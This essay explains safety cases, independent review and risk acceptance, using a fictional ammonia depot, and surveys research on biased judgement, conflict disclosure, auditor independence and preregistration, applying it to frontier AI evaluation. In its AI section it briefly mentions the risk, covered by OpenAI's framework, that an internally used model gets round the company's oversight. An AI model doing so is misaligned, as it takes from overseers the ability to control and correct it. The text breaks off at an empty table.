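# Independent review, pre-specified criteria and risk acceptance for safety evidence

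## Safety evidence, its review and the acceptance of risk

Safety assurance is the work of establishing that a hazardous system is safe enough to use before people rely on it. In nuclear power, defence, aviation and spaceflight, engineers produce evidence about what could go wrong and how well the safeguards hold. People with less at stake in the answer review that evidence, and a named person with the authority to do so then accepts whatever risk is left. Organisations keep these jobs separate because the people who built a system usually want to see it run, and because a sound analysis of a danger does not settle whether anyone ought to bear it. Many also write down in advance the results a system must achieve, so that nobody can change the criteria after seeing how it performed. Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to adopt these practices, though so far only in part.

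### Hazard, risk and the safety case

Take a fertiliser depot that wants to bring a new ammonia tank into use. (The depot and its figures are fictional.)

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, and here it is the ammonia, which burns the lungs and can kill. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity, so the same tank poses a smaller risk on an empty plain than beside a school. The depot's engineers worry most about overfilling. They expect a tanker driver to leave the pump running after the tank is full about once a year, so they fit two level sensors, either of which closes the inlet valve. Residual risk is the risk that remains with all the planned safeguards in place. Both sensors might fail during the same delivery, or a lorry might hit the pipework, which no level sensor would prevent.

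An acceptance criterion is a stated result or condition that the depot must meet before anyone may accept the residual risk. The depot's two criteria are that its analysis shows an overflow frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years and that the inlet valve closes within five seconds in each of fifty trial fillings.

To show that it has met them, the depot writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The setting matters because a case that assumes small tankers does not cover large ones with faster pumps. The UK Ministry of Defence gives much the same definition in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of its online guidance for equipment projects. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write of systems that are "acceptably safe", which implies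 that someone has to accept the risk. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, treat a system as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

British nuclear inspectors expect to be able to follow a trail from claims through arguments to evidence, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) defines these terms for them. A claim is a statement that someone could show to be true or false with suitable confidence. The depot claims that its tank will overflow no more than once in 10,000 years. An argument is the reasoning that connects the claim to the facts. In the depot's argument, an overflow requires a driver's mistake, which happens about once a year, and the failure of both sensors. Each sensor fails to respond one time in 100, so if the two fail independently, both will fail together one time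 in 10,000 (100 × 100). Evidence is the facts themselves, which for the depot are the delivery logs, the sensor maker's failure records, and the fifty trial fillings, in all of which the valve closed in time.

Fifty successes in fifty trials do not show that the shut-off meets the depot's required failure rate of 0.01 per cent. A shut-off that failed 6 per cent of the time would still pass all fifty trials about once in twenty attempts (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045), so at the usual 95 per cent confidence the trials rule out only failure rates above roughly 6 per cent. The safety argument has to rule out rates between 0.01 and 6 per cent by other means, which is a good reason for the Office for Nuclear Regulation to want several different types of evidence for any key claim.

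In ASEMS, the Ministry of Defence also ranks arguments by strength, with deduction first, then induction that goes beyond the available evidence, then expert judgement or custom. The depot's multiplication is deductive if its inputs are accepted. The inference from fifty trials in June to a delivery in January is inductive. If the case also relies on an engineer's word that the ground under the tank will not settle, that part is expert judgement.

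### Who decides what

| Role | What the role decides | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | What to claim and what evidence to offer | The design engineers who write the safety case |
| Checker | Whether the producer's work contains mistakes | A colleague who reworks the sums and compares the report with the trial records |
| Reviewer | Whether the evidence supports the safety claim | An engineer from outside the project, with no stake in the opening date |
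| Risk acceptor | Whether to use the system despite the residual risk | The site director, by name |
| Regulator | Whether the operator has met its legal duties, and whether to permit or stop the activity | A government safety inspector |

Checking and reviewing are different tasks, though people often confuse them. A safety argument can fail to support its conclusion even when a checker finds every calculation correct, so a reviewer has to assess the argument itself. How independent the reviewer should be from the people who produced the evidence depends largely on how severe an accident could be.

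Reviewing and accepting are harder to keep separate, and the Ministry of Defence uses three verbs in ASEMS to distinguish them. People sign the safety case report, a summary at a particular date, because the Ministry considers that nobody can approve the whole body of evidence as such. Someone who *agrees* the report confirms that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the situation. Someone who *endorses* it asserts that it meets policy, procedure and good practice. Only someone who *authorises* it accepts responsibility. For army equipment, the duty holder, who answers for the equipment in use, signs the final safety case jointly with the project's safety delegate.

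Even if the depot's reviewer finds the claimed rate of once in 10,000 years sound, the director still has to decide whether to accept the risk. That means asking whether the families across the road should live with that chance, what the depot gains by running the tank, and whether a modest sum would reduce the risk further (the British legal test here is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable"). The reviewer has studied sensors and valves and has no mandate to decide for the neighbours.

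In ASEMS, the Ministry treats "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion for a safety case and leaves the duty holder to decide whether to use the equipment anyway, which military necessity might justify. If a risk is still unacceptable after every practicable measure has been taken, the decision goes to officers or officials of two-star rank, whose written agreement must explain the circumstances in which they consider the exposure acceptable.

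According to Froome (2005), in *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments*, the independent safety auditor on a British defence project has no veto, and the project team may overrule the auditor's recommendations. To make it harder for a team under pressure to ignore the reviewer, the Ministry's ASEMS requires whoever rejects independent advice to write a justification with evidence. If a project repeatedly discounts the same safety advice, more senior safety staff must endorse its reasons. A clear advantage of leaving the decision to the project is that it cannot later excuse itself by saying the reviewer passed the system. Similarly, the Ministry holds that a regulator's approval does not relieve a project of its own responsibility.

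Buhl and colleagues describe a standard sequence in which a developer produces the safety case, an internal or external party reviews it, and decision-makers then receive it. They note that one body, such as a regulator, sometimes both reviews the case and decides. Such a body still has two questions to answer, and it should be able to show its reasons for each answer.

### Audit, assessment and advice

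A reviewer may audit whether people followed the procedure, assess whether the evidence supports the claim, or advise people on what to do next.

An auditor at the depot would find nothing wrong, because the plan called for fifty trial fillings, the team carried out fifty, and a competent person signed each record. An assessor would walk along the pipework and see that both sensors close the same valve. If that valve sticks once in 500 closures, the tank will overflow about once in 500 years however good the sensors are, which is twenty times as often as the depot claims. The trials would probably not have revealed this, since a valve that sticks that rarely will close fifty times without a fault nine times in ten. A recommendation to give each sensor its own valve would be advice rather than assessment.

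A 1991 interim British defence standard created the independent reviewer's post. The draft called the post "independent safety assessor" until a steering committee changed "assessor" to "auditor" late in the drafting. Froome, one of the standard's two principal authors, blames that change for years of confusion over what the job includes. Some contractors might refuse to hand over failure data on the ground that analysing data is not part of an audit. Froome rejects this, arguing that safety is a property of the equipment, not of the process that produced it, so nobody can judge it by inspecting the process alone. He helped create the role and so might be expected to want it broad, but the Ministry's current guidance in ASEMS also gives more credit to arguments from evidence about the product than to appeals to how a team developed it.

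Reviewers lose their independence most easily when they give advice. Froome's classic example is a contractor who asks the auditor to rewrite a passage the auditor has just found unsatisfactory. An auditor who agrees becomes partly responsible for the safety argument and will next be judging his or her own work. But saying only that the passage is unacceptable doesn't help anyone. Froome would let reviewers explain what is wrong, point to published standards or similar projects, and give general advice that helps the project reach its own decision. The depot's reviewer may explain that the shared valve defeats the claim and name a standard on independent shut-offs, but should leave the design of the new pipework to the engineers.

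### How the safety case became a legal duty in Britain

For much of the twentieth century, safety assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport meant following specific design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that, after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. In Britain, an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974. From 1984, regulations required the most dangerous onshore sites to submit written safety reports, but offshore oil and gas stayed under detailed rules.

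The turning point was the explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, on the night of 6 July 1988. The crew started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. He criticised the government's inspections of the platform as superficial. He recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and that responsibility for offshore safety move from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator. Regulations made safety cases a legal requirement offshore in 1992 and on the railways in 1994.

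Before the reform, an operator could satisfy an inspector on each detailed rule without anyone asking whether the platform as a whole would survive a fire. Under a safety case regime, the operator must make that argument itself and take responsibility for it. Nuclear sites have a similar duty. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, licence condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, though the regulator does not prescribe its format. Another point in the regulator's guide comes from Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which said that writing a safety case should get people to look hard for ways to make an accident less likely or less harmful.

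The duty has spread widely, but it is hard to establish whether it has made industry safer. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that there is little empirical evidence of their effect, and that critics accuse them of creating false assurance because a good case is so hard to write and review. Most practitioners think safety cases work. Their opinion is some evidence, but they may be biased because they write the cases themselves.

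### The counterparts in AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, produce safety evidence under different names. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially dangerous things such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Like the depot's trial fillings, it is evidence that needs an argument before it supports any claim about safety. A system card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a model to describe the model, the tests and the results. A risk report goes further and gives the developer's reasoning about how much risk its models pose with safeguards in place, and why it considers that risk acceptable. Of these documents, the risk report is the closest to a safety case.

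A frontier safety framework is a company-wide policy that lists dangerous model capabilities, sets thresholds for them, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model crosses one. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, compared three of these policies in an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three included conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards proved insufficient, and expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

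A framework covers every model that a company builds, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting. Buhl and colleagues also stress that showing a model stays below the framework's thresholds demonstrates only compliance, while a safety case must also explain why compliance keeps the risk acceptable. For example, the depot's owner might have a rule that no tank at any of its sites may be more than 90 per cent full. Following the rule is little evidence that this tank is safe unless someone has justified the 90 per cent limit.

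Their own sketch of an AI safety case is purely illustrative. Its acceptance criterion, much like the depot's, is that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence includes evaluation results, expert consultation on where to draw the red lines, and reports from outside testers who attacked the system. No practicable number of evaluations could measure a probability that small. As with the ammonia tank, the argument has to connect the evidence to the criterion, but here there is no manufacturer's record of failures over many years to support it.

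Some of this documentation now has to meet legal requirements. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its older Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The new framework's risk processes apply to covered models that the company has released externally, and to models in internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets round the company's oversight. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

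The developer usually writes the evidence, judges it and accepts the risk. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still took place inside the companies that build the models. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company makes the determinations itself, though an internal advisory group may review them and a committee of its foundation's board provides oversight. OpenAI had by then invited four outside organisations to examine parts of this work from inside the company. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) considered the terms much narrower than what its chief executive had promised in September.

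## Experiments on biased judgement and two ways to limit it

A company can misjudge its own safety evidence without anyone being dishonest. Motivated judgement means reading evidence in a way that favours one's own interests, often without noticing. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a classic study in which students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a contentious football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Students from each university counted fewer fouls by their own team than students from the other university did.

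Later experiments measured this effect and tried to remove it. Two remedies bear directly on safety work. One is to separate the reviewer from whoever wants a particular answer, and the best evidence for it is a large randomised trial in India. The other is pre-specification, or fixing the tests, scoring rules and acceptance criteria in a dated record before anyone sees the results. Many more studies examine pre-specification, but most compare groups that also differed in other ways.

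### Learning one's side before reading the file

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) asked pairs of students to settle a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed what a judge who had read the same case file had awarded, and earned a reward for a close guess. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and the others learned them afterwards.

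When students knew their side before reading the case, the motorcyclists' guesses exceeded the drivers' by about $18,600 on average, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and only 6 per cent failed to settle. Both groups read the same pages and had the same reasons to bargain hard, so the difference must have arisen largely during the reading, as students took in the facts that suited them. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found largely similar results.

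Random assignment makes this evidence more convincing than a survey of practising lawyers. Lawyers predict outcomes that favour their own clients, but, as Spamann (2024) notes, they also choose which side to work for. Someone who already thinks insurers usually deserve to win may well go to work for them. A survey of AI developers would have the same problem, since people who think a technology is manageable are probably more willing to build it.

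Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, give a fuller account of how this happens. Participants acted as prosecutor or defence counsel in a criminal case, then left the role and predicted the court's ruling. Although they were offered a substantial payment for accuracy, their predictions still leaned towards the side they had represented. Engel and Glöckner argue that people look for a coherent story, so once they favour one conclusion, they distort the rest of the evidence to fit it.

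Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because the bias persisted after people no longer had any reason to be biased. If money or ambition were the only cause, a company could make an engineer neutral by moving him from the project to the review team and paying him a flat salary. But if the role itself shapes how people read the evidence, he will still interpret the file as he did on the project.

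Warning people about the bias does little to help. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff report that telling bargainers about it did not change its size or make the pairs settle more often. The bargainers expected the other side to be biased but thought they would not be.

A more specific instruction, to write down the weaknesses in one's own position, did work. In the 1997 experiment, 98 business students bargained over the motorcycle case, and about half of them had to list their weaknesses first. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 among these students and $21,783 among the rest. Only one of their 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 other pairs. The instructions also told these students that judges' rulings often disappoint people in their position, so some may have moderated their predictions because they thought the experimenters wanted them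 to. Spamann's later experiment, *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, is less encouraging. Asking the producer of a safety case to list its weak points takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it can't replace a separate reviewer.

### Auditors and other hired experts

Training, professional standards and concern for their reputations might guard professionals against bias. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) with 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor.

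Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor. If the client made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about four times in 100. The auditors also put more favourable figures on the accounts when the company was their client, but that difference was not statistically significant. The printed test statistic and probability for that difference do not match, so one of them must be a misprint.

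The effect was eight percentage points even though the auditors had only read who their client was. They never met anyone, had no fee at stake and did not have to defend their answers. They also had unusual reasons for caution, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". A real client with a contract to renew could easily have more influence, though an auditor's fear of being sued might counteract this.

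To test whether money was the cause, Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment with 112 members of the public in groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a fictional company, and each had an agent. The agents advised their clients and gave the experimenter a private valuation, which they were asked to make as impartial as possible. Agents earned a bonus if their private valuation was within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance. On average, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

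Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some could hope for future business from the client. These incentives did not significantly change their private valuations. With only 56 agents in six groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but a flat fee was clearly not enough to make agents neutral. Agents admitted to some bias but badly underestimated it. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but their valuations were on average $4.2 million below the professors'.

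A third experiment paid every agent a flat fee and varied how well agents and clients knew each other. Agents who never met their clients erred in the client's favour by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest. The difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.11), so it gives only weak support to keeping reviewers away from the people whose work they judge. The agents were also overconfident. More than half bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only a quarter of the valuations were.

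Every agent in these two experiments had served a client before trying to be impartial, like a reviewer who has already helped to make the case. The results support Froome's worry that an auditor who rewrites a contractor's safety argument cannot then judge it. They are less informative about a reviewer who is new to the evidence, because neither experiment included a group without a client.

Forensic psychologists come closer to that situation. *More Than a Feelin'* (Knutson and colleagues, 2015) reports that, given the same facts, psychological experts who believed the prosecution had hired them gave defendants higher risk scores than experts who believed they were working for the defence. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013), 108 practising experts scored case files for what they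 thought was a paying client. They had to judge from a file how dangerous someone was, which is closer to a safety reviewer's job than valuing a company is.

### Disclosing the conflict

A common response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Readers who see that a developer paid for an evaluation can then discount its findings. This works only if readers know how much to discount them and disclosure does not make the adviser's conduct worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that both conditions can fail.

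In the experiment, 147 students played a guessing game with jars of coins. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more the closer their guess came to its value. Others, the advisers, examined the jars closely and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. In one version of the game, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only one of these versions disclosed this to the estimator, in a note in large bold type. Cain reports in his dissertation that the jars held $18.16 on average.

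| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Excess over adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

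When their conflict of interest was disclosed, advisers exaggerated more than twice as much. Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Estimators did discount the advice by about $2.50 more after a disclosure, but this was not enough to offset the $4 increase in the advice itself.

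One flaw in the experiment is that students tended to undervalue the jars even when they had every reason to be accurate, so an adviser who exaggerated sometimes ended up closer to the truth. For the same reason, a hidden conflict did estimators almost no harm (their average error was slightly lower than with honest advisers). Cain and his co-authors therefore ran another experiment using house prices, about which participants had better information, and *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined the suggested mechanisms more closely.

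In 2019 Sah repeated the main study from the 2011 paper. Advisers again gave more biased advice when the people they advised knew of the conflict of interest. Disclosure had weak or no effects on those people in her data, but when she combined the two studies, they ended up with less money after a disclosure. Her earlier experiments had found settings in which disclosure made advisers less biased.

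Disclosure seems to work best when advisers can still avoid the conflict of interest. In three experiments with real money, Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that it could help then, because advisers can turn down the conflicting interest and have nothing to disclose. Cain and Banker (2020) are more doubtful, arguing in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure does well in laboratories mainly when the experiment makes it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain has an original finding to defend, but the objection is fair, because an evaluator who has sincerely convinced himself of a favourable reading won't appear to be lying.

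An AI developer should still disclose who paid for an evaluation and what access the evaluators had. Hiding these facts would be worse, and evaluators who know that the terms will become public may insist on better ones. But a reader who learns that the developer chose and paid the evaluator cannot tell how much to discount the results.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2019), a full report on the Gujarat trial, describes this way of hiring auditors as common in regulated markets.

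*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial, run with the regulator, covering 473 plants. About half carried on as before. Each of the others was assigned a random auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant could not pick a lenient auditor or withhold payment. Technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors were also paid more for accurate reports.

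Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, but the researchers' measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. Auditors' readings also tended to fall just below the limit, which is hard to explain by honest error. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The plants then cut their emissions by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely plants differ from one another).

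This is the strongest evidence that independence can improve reporting, because it comes from working auditors and plants were randomly assigned to the new rules. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the terms of their work must explain at least part of the improvement.

Nobody can tell from the trial which of the changes made the difference, because every plant in the reformed half had random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. The fear of being caught may have been enough on its own, in which case plants could keep choosing their auditors as long as someone checked the readings. Or the checks may have mattered little once auditors no longer had a client to please. The accuracy bonus came a year later, but comparing the two years does not isolate its effect either, because by then the auditors also had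 a year's experience of the new system. Separating the effects would take a larger trial in which some plants got only central payment, others got only repeat checks, and so on.

The misreporting in Gujarat also differed in kind from that in the laboratory. Moore's agents apparently believed their slanted valuations, while many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their readings were false. Someone who knowingly misreports will respond to pay and the risk of exposure. An honest reviewer who has come to share the project team's view of the evidence may not, and the better protection against that bias is to use a reviewer who has never worked on the project. Safety standards accordingly set out several grades of independence.

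Safety reviewers also have no independent measurement to compare with a risk estimate. In the Gujarat study, a technician could go back to the same chimney and check the auditor's reading, but nobody can measure the chance that an ammonia tank will overflow within 10,000 years. A second team can repeat an AI evaluation if the developer gives it the same access, but it can't measure the chance of the catastrophe that the evaluation is supposed to rule out.

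### How flexible analysis produces good results

An independent reviewer can still go wrong if the producer has chosen which results to show. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) demonstrated this in *False-Positive Psychology* by producing evidence for an impossible effect, that listening to a song makes people younger. They randomly assigned 20 students to hear either the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then reported that those who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04).

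The researchers had used real data, but they had collected several measures, checked the results repeatedly as more students took part, left out a third group who had listened to another song, and adjusted for the age of each student's father. They then reported only the combination that worked.

Scientists usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. For a single test, this keeps the false-positive rate at 5 per cent. A researcher who runs two unrelated tests and reports whichever succeeds has a false-positive rate of nearly 10 per cent (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975). Simmons and colleagues simulated thousands of experiments in which there was no real effect. Choosing between two related measures raised the rate to 9.5 per cent. Adding ten participants to each group when the first result was not significant raised it to 7.7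 per cent on its own. A researcher who did both, and was also free to drop one of three groups and adjust for participants' sex, would find a significant effect 60.7 per cent of the time.

The same thing could happen at the depot without anyone cheating. A shut-off that fails 6 per cent of the time has about a 4.5 per cent chance of passing fifty trial fillings in a row. Suppose the team restarts the series after a failure for a reason that sounds reasonable, such as a loose hose that day. With up to three attempts, the chance of a clean series rises to about 13 per cent (1 − 0.955³), and with up to ten it rises to 37 per cent. If the safety case then reports only the last fifty fillings, even a careful reviewer will find nothing wrong with them.

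AI evaluators have at least as much freedom. They choose how many attempts a model gets at each task, which tools it may use, how to prompt it, which faulty tasks to throw out and how to grade a half-finished answer. Each choice may be defensible, but evaluators who make it after seeing the score will probably be more forgiving if they like the score.

Simmons and colleagues asked authors to decide beforehand when to stop collecting data and to report every measure and every group. Preregistration goes further by having researchers deposit a dated plan before the study begins. They can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell a prediction from something the researchers noticed later.

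### Results with and without registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, for which researchers had registered a main outcome in advance, only two (8 per cent) found such a benefit.

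This drop may have causes other than registration, although people often cite it as the effect of registration. Researchers had registered all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Heart patients were receiving better routine care, which left less for a new drug to add, and earlier researchers may already have found the treatments with large effects. Kaplan and Irvin tested two other explanations, industry sponsorship and the use of placebos, and neither explained the trend. They also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. Without a registered main outcome, some of those researchers might have presented their trial as a success. The exact size of the drop deserves little weight, but this last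 finding strongly suggests that registration had some effect.

In psychology the contrast is just as large. A Registered Report is an article that a journal reviews and accepts based on its plan, promising to publish it whatever the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary articles. The data supported that hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary articles and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports.

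Psychologists' hypotheses are surely not right 96 per cent of the time, so much of the ordinary literature's success rate must come from selection. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from fixing the analysis in advance, because Registered Reports also remove the journal's preference for positive results and let reviewers improve the plan. More than half of the Registered Reports in the sample repeated earlier studies, often ones that somebody already doubted. Without these, the success rate is still only 50 per cent, so replications are not the main explanation, but researchers may also choose the format for their riskier ideas. As in Gujarat, the benefit comes from several changes made together, which nobody has tested separately.

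### Plans that nobody checks

A registered plan has little effect if no one compares it with the published result. For six weeks in late 2015, Goldacre and colleagues made this comparison for every clinical trial in five leading medical journals, and published the findings as *COMPare* (2019). All five journals endorsed guidelines requiring authors to report the outcomes they had specified and to explain any changes.

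Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, trials correctly reported 76 per cent of their planned main outcomes and 55 per cent of their secondary ones, and added more than five undeclared outcomes. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. Some editors objected that a registry entry is often a poor summary of what researchers planned, and that there can be good reasons to change an outcome. Both points are true, but the guidelines already allowed researchers to change outcomes if they declared the changes.

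In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko and colleagues (2023) credited methods including preregistration for their high success rate in repeating experiments, and stated that they had preregistered their own analyses. Critics found no plan in the registrations for the analysis behind the main claim, and the journal retracted the article in September 2024. The researchers were experts in these methods, and the article had passed peer review.

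Vague plans are another weakness. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test results from randomised trials in leading economics journals. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to signs that researchers had searched for significant results, but studies with a complete analysis plan showed fewer such signs. Here too, researchers chose whether to write a full plan, and careful researchers may be more likely to do so. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have a lower rate of positive results, although they did have larger samples.

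Other critics, such as Szollosi and colleagues (2020) in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, doubt the idea of preregistration itself. They argue that a test is only as good as the theory behind it, and that writing down a poor test in advance does not improve it. This objection matters more in safety work, where the important danger may be one nobody thought to test for. If the depot's plan never mentioned the shared valve, following it faithfully would not have revealed the fault. A team that thinks it need only follow the plan could even become less safe.

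An engineer can follow a plan and still investigate whatever looks odd, as long as the report says which tests were planned and which were added later. A test that uncovers a danger should count even if it wasn't in the plan. The rules should be strict about changes that make the results look better, because a team with a stake in the outcome is tempted to make them.

### Evidence from safety reviewers

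The people in these experiments and trials were students, members of the public, accountants, forensic experts and pollution auditors, and the registration studies concern medicine, psychology and economics. None of the participants was reviewing a safety case or evaluating an AI model, so applying the results to a nuclear inspector or an AI evaluator requires arguing that the situations are similar.

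The argument that judgement is biased is fairly strong, because the bias appeared among students and working professionals, in disputes over money, guilt and company accounts. It is presumably stronger where evidence leaves room for interpretation, as safety evidence nearly always does, but none of these experiments varied how ambiguous the evidence was.

The case for separation is weaker because it rests heavily on the Gujarat experiment, where auditors took simple measurements that others could repeat. Outside evaluators of AI models depend on the developer for access as well as fees, and central payment would not change their dependence on access. Pre-specification should carry over more easily, because repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck in the same way for a valve, a drug or a language model.

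A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could plant known faults in a safety case, send it to working reviewers, and tell half of them that the developer had commissioned the review and the other half that a regulator had. Some reviewers in each half could commit to their acceptance criteria before seeing the results. Comparing how many faults each group found would show how much the client's identity affects a safety review and whether committing to criteria first makes a difference.

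## Choosing how separate the reviewer must be

A reviewer is independent when the people who produce, own or benefit from the safety case cannot influence the review. A reviewer can be independent in one respect but not in another. The auditors in Gujarat, for example, worked for separate companies but relied on the plants for their fees. Whoever chooses a reviewer therefore has to ask which ties to the producer remain and which of them could distort the result.

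### The ties and what each can do

| Tie to the producer | What can go wrong | How to cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | The reviewer defends work or advice of their own | Choose someone who wrote none of the case and gave no specific advice on it |
| Line management | A manager who wants the system running softens or delays the findings | Have the reviewer report to someone outside the project |
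| Budget | The project cuts the reviewer's hours when the findings become awkward | Pay for the review from money the project does not control |
| Career | The reviewer hopes for a promotion from the people under review | Let someone else decide the reviewer's pay and next job |
| Commercial interest | The reviewer's firm wants the next contract, or sells parts of the system | Let another body choose and pay the firm, and exclude suppliers |
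| Shared methods and assumptions | The reviewer overlooks whatever the producer overlooked | Choose someone with different training, who builds a separate analysis |

A reviewer who gives a project specific advice becomes almost as tied to the work as if they had written it. *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), a guide by the ISA Working Group, a committee of four British professional bodies, therefore recommends that a project needing detailed help hire a separate consultant.

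Under Froome's demanding test for the career tie, a searching assessment should improve the reviewer's prospects. An engineer in the depot's safety department who reports to nobody on the tank project could still fail this test if their next promotion would be to a job under the operations manager. Froome modelled the defence auditor's post partly on the health and safety department of Britain's former state electricity generator, which was separate from operations all the way up to the board. Few people at that level have a stake in both the review and the opening date.

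Commercial interests can also make a reviewer too harsh. A competitor might gain from an unfavourable report, and would remember any trade secrets learned during the review. Froome accepts that a contractor may refuse a reviewer from a rival firm, but notes that this makes it harder to find a reviewer who knows the field.

### How the standards grade independence

The best-known scheme is in IEC 61508, a standard for electrical and electronic safety systems that many industries have adapted. Its first edition (IEC, 1997) recommends a minimum level of independence that rises with the harm a failure could cause. The table below paraphrases these recommendations.

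| Likely harm if the safety system fails | Minimum for a familiar design | Minimum for a novel or complex design |
|---|---|---|
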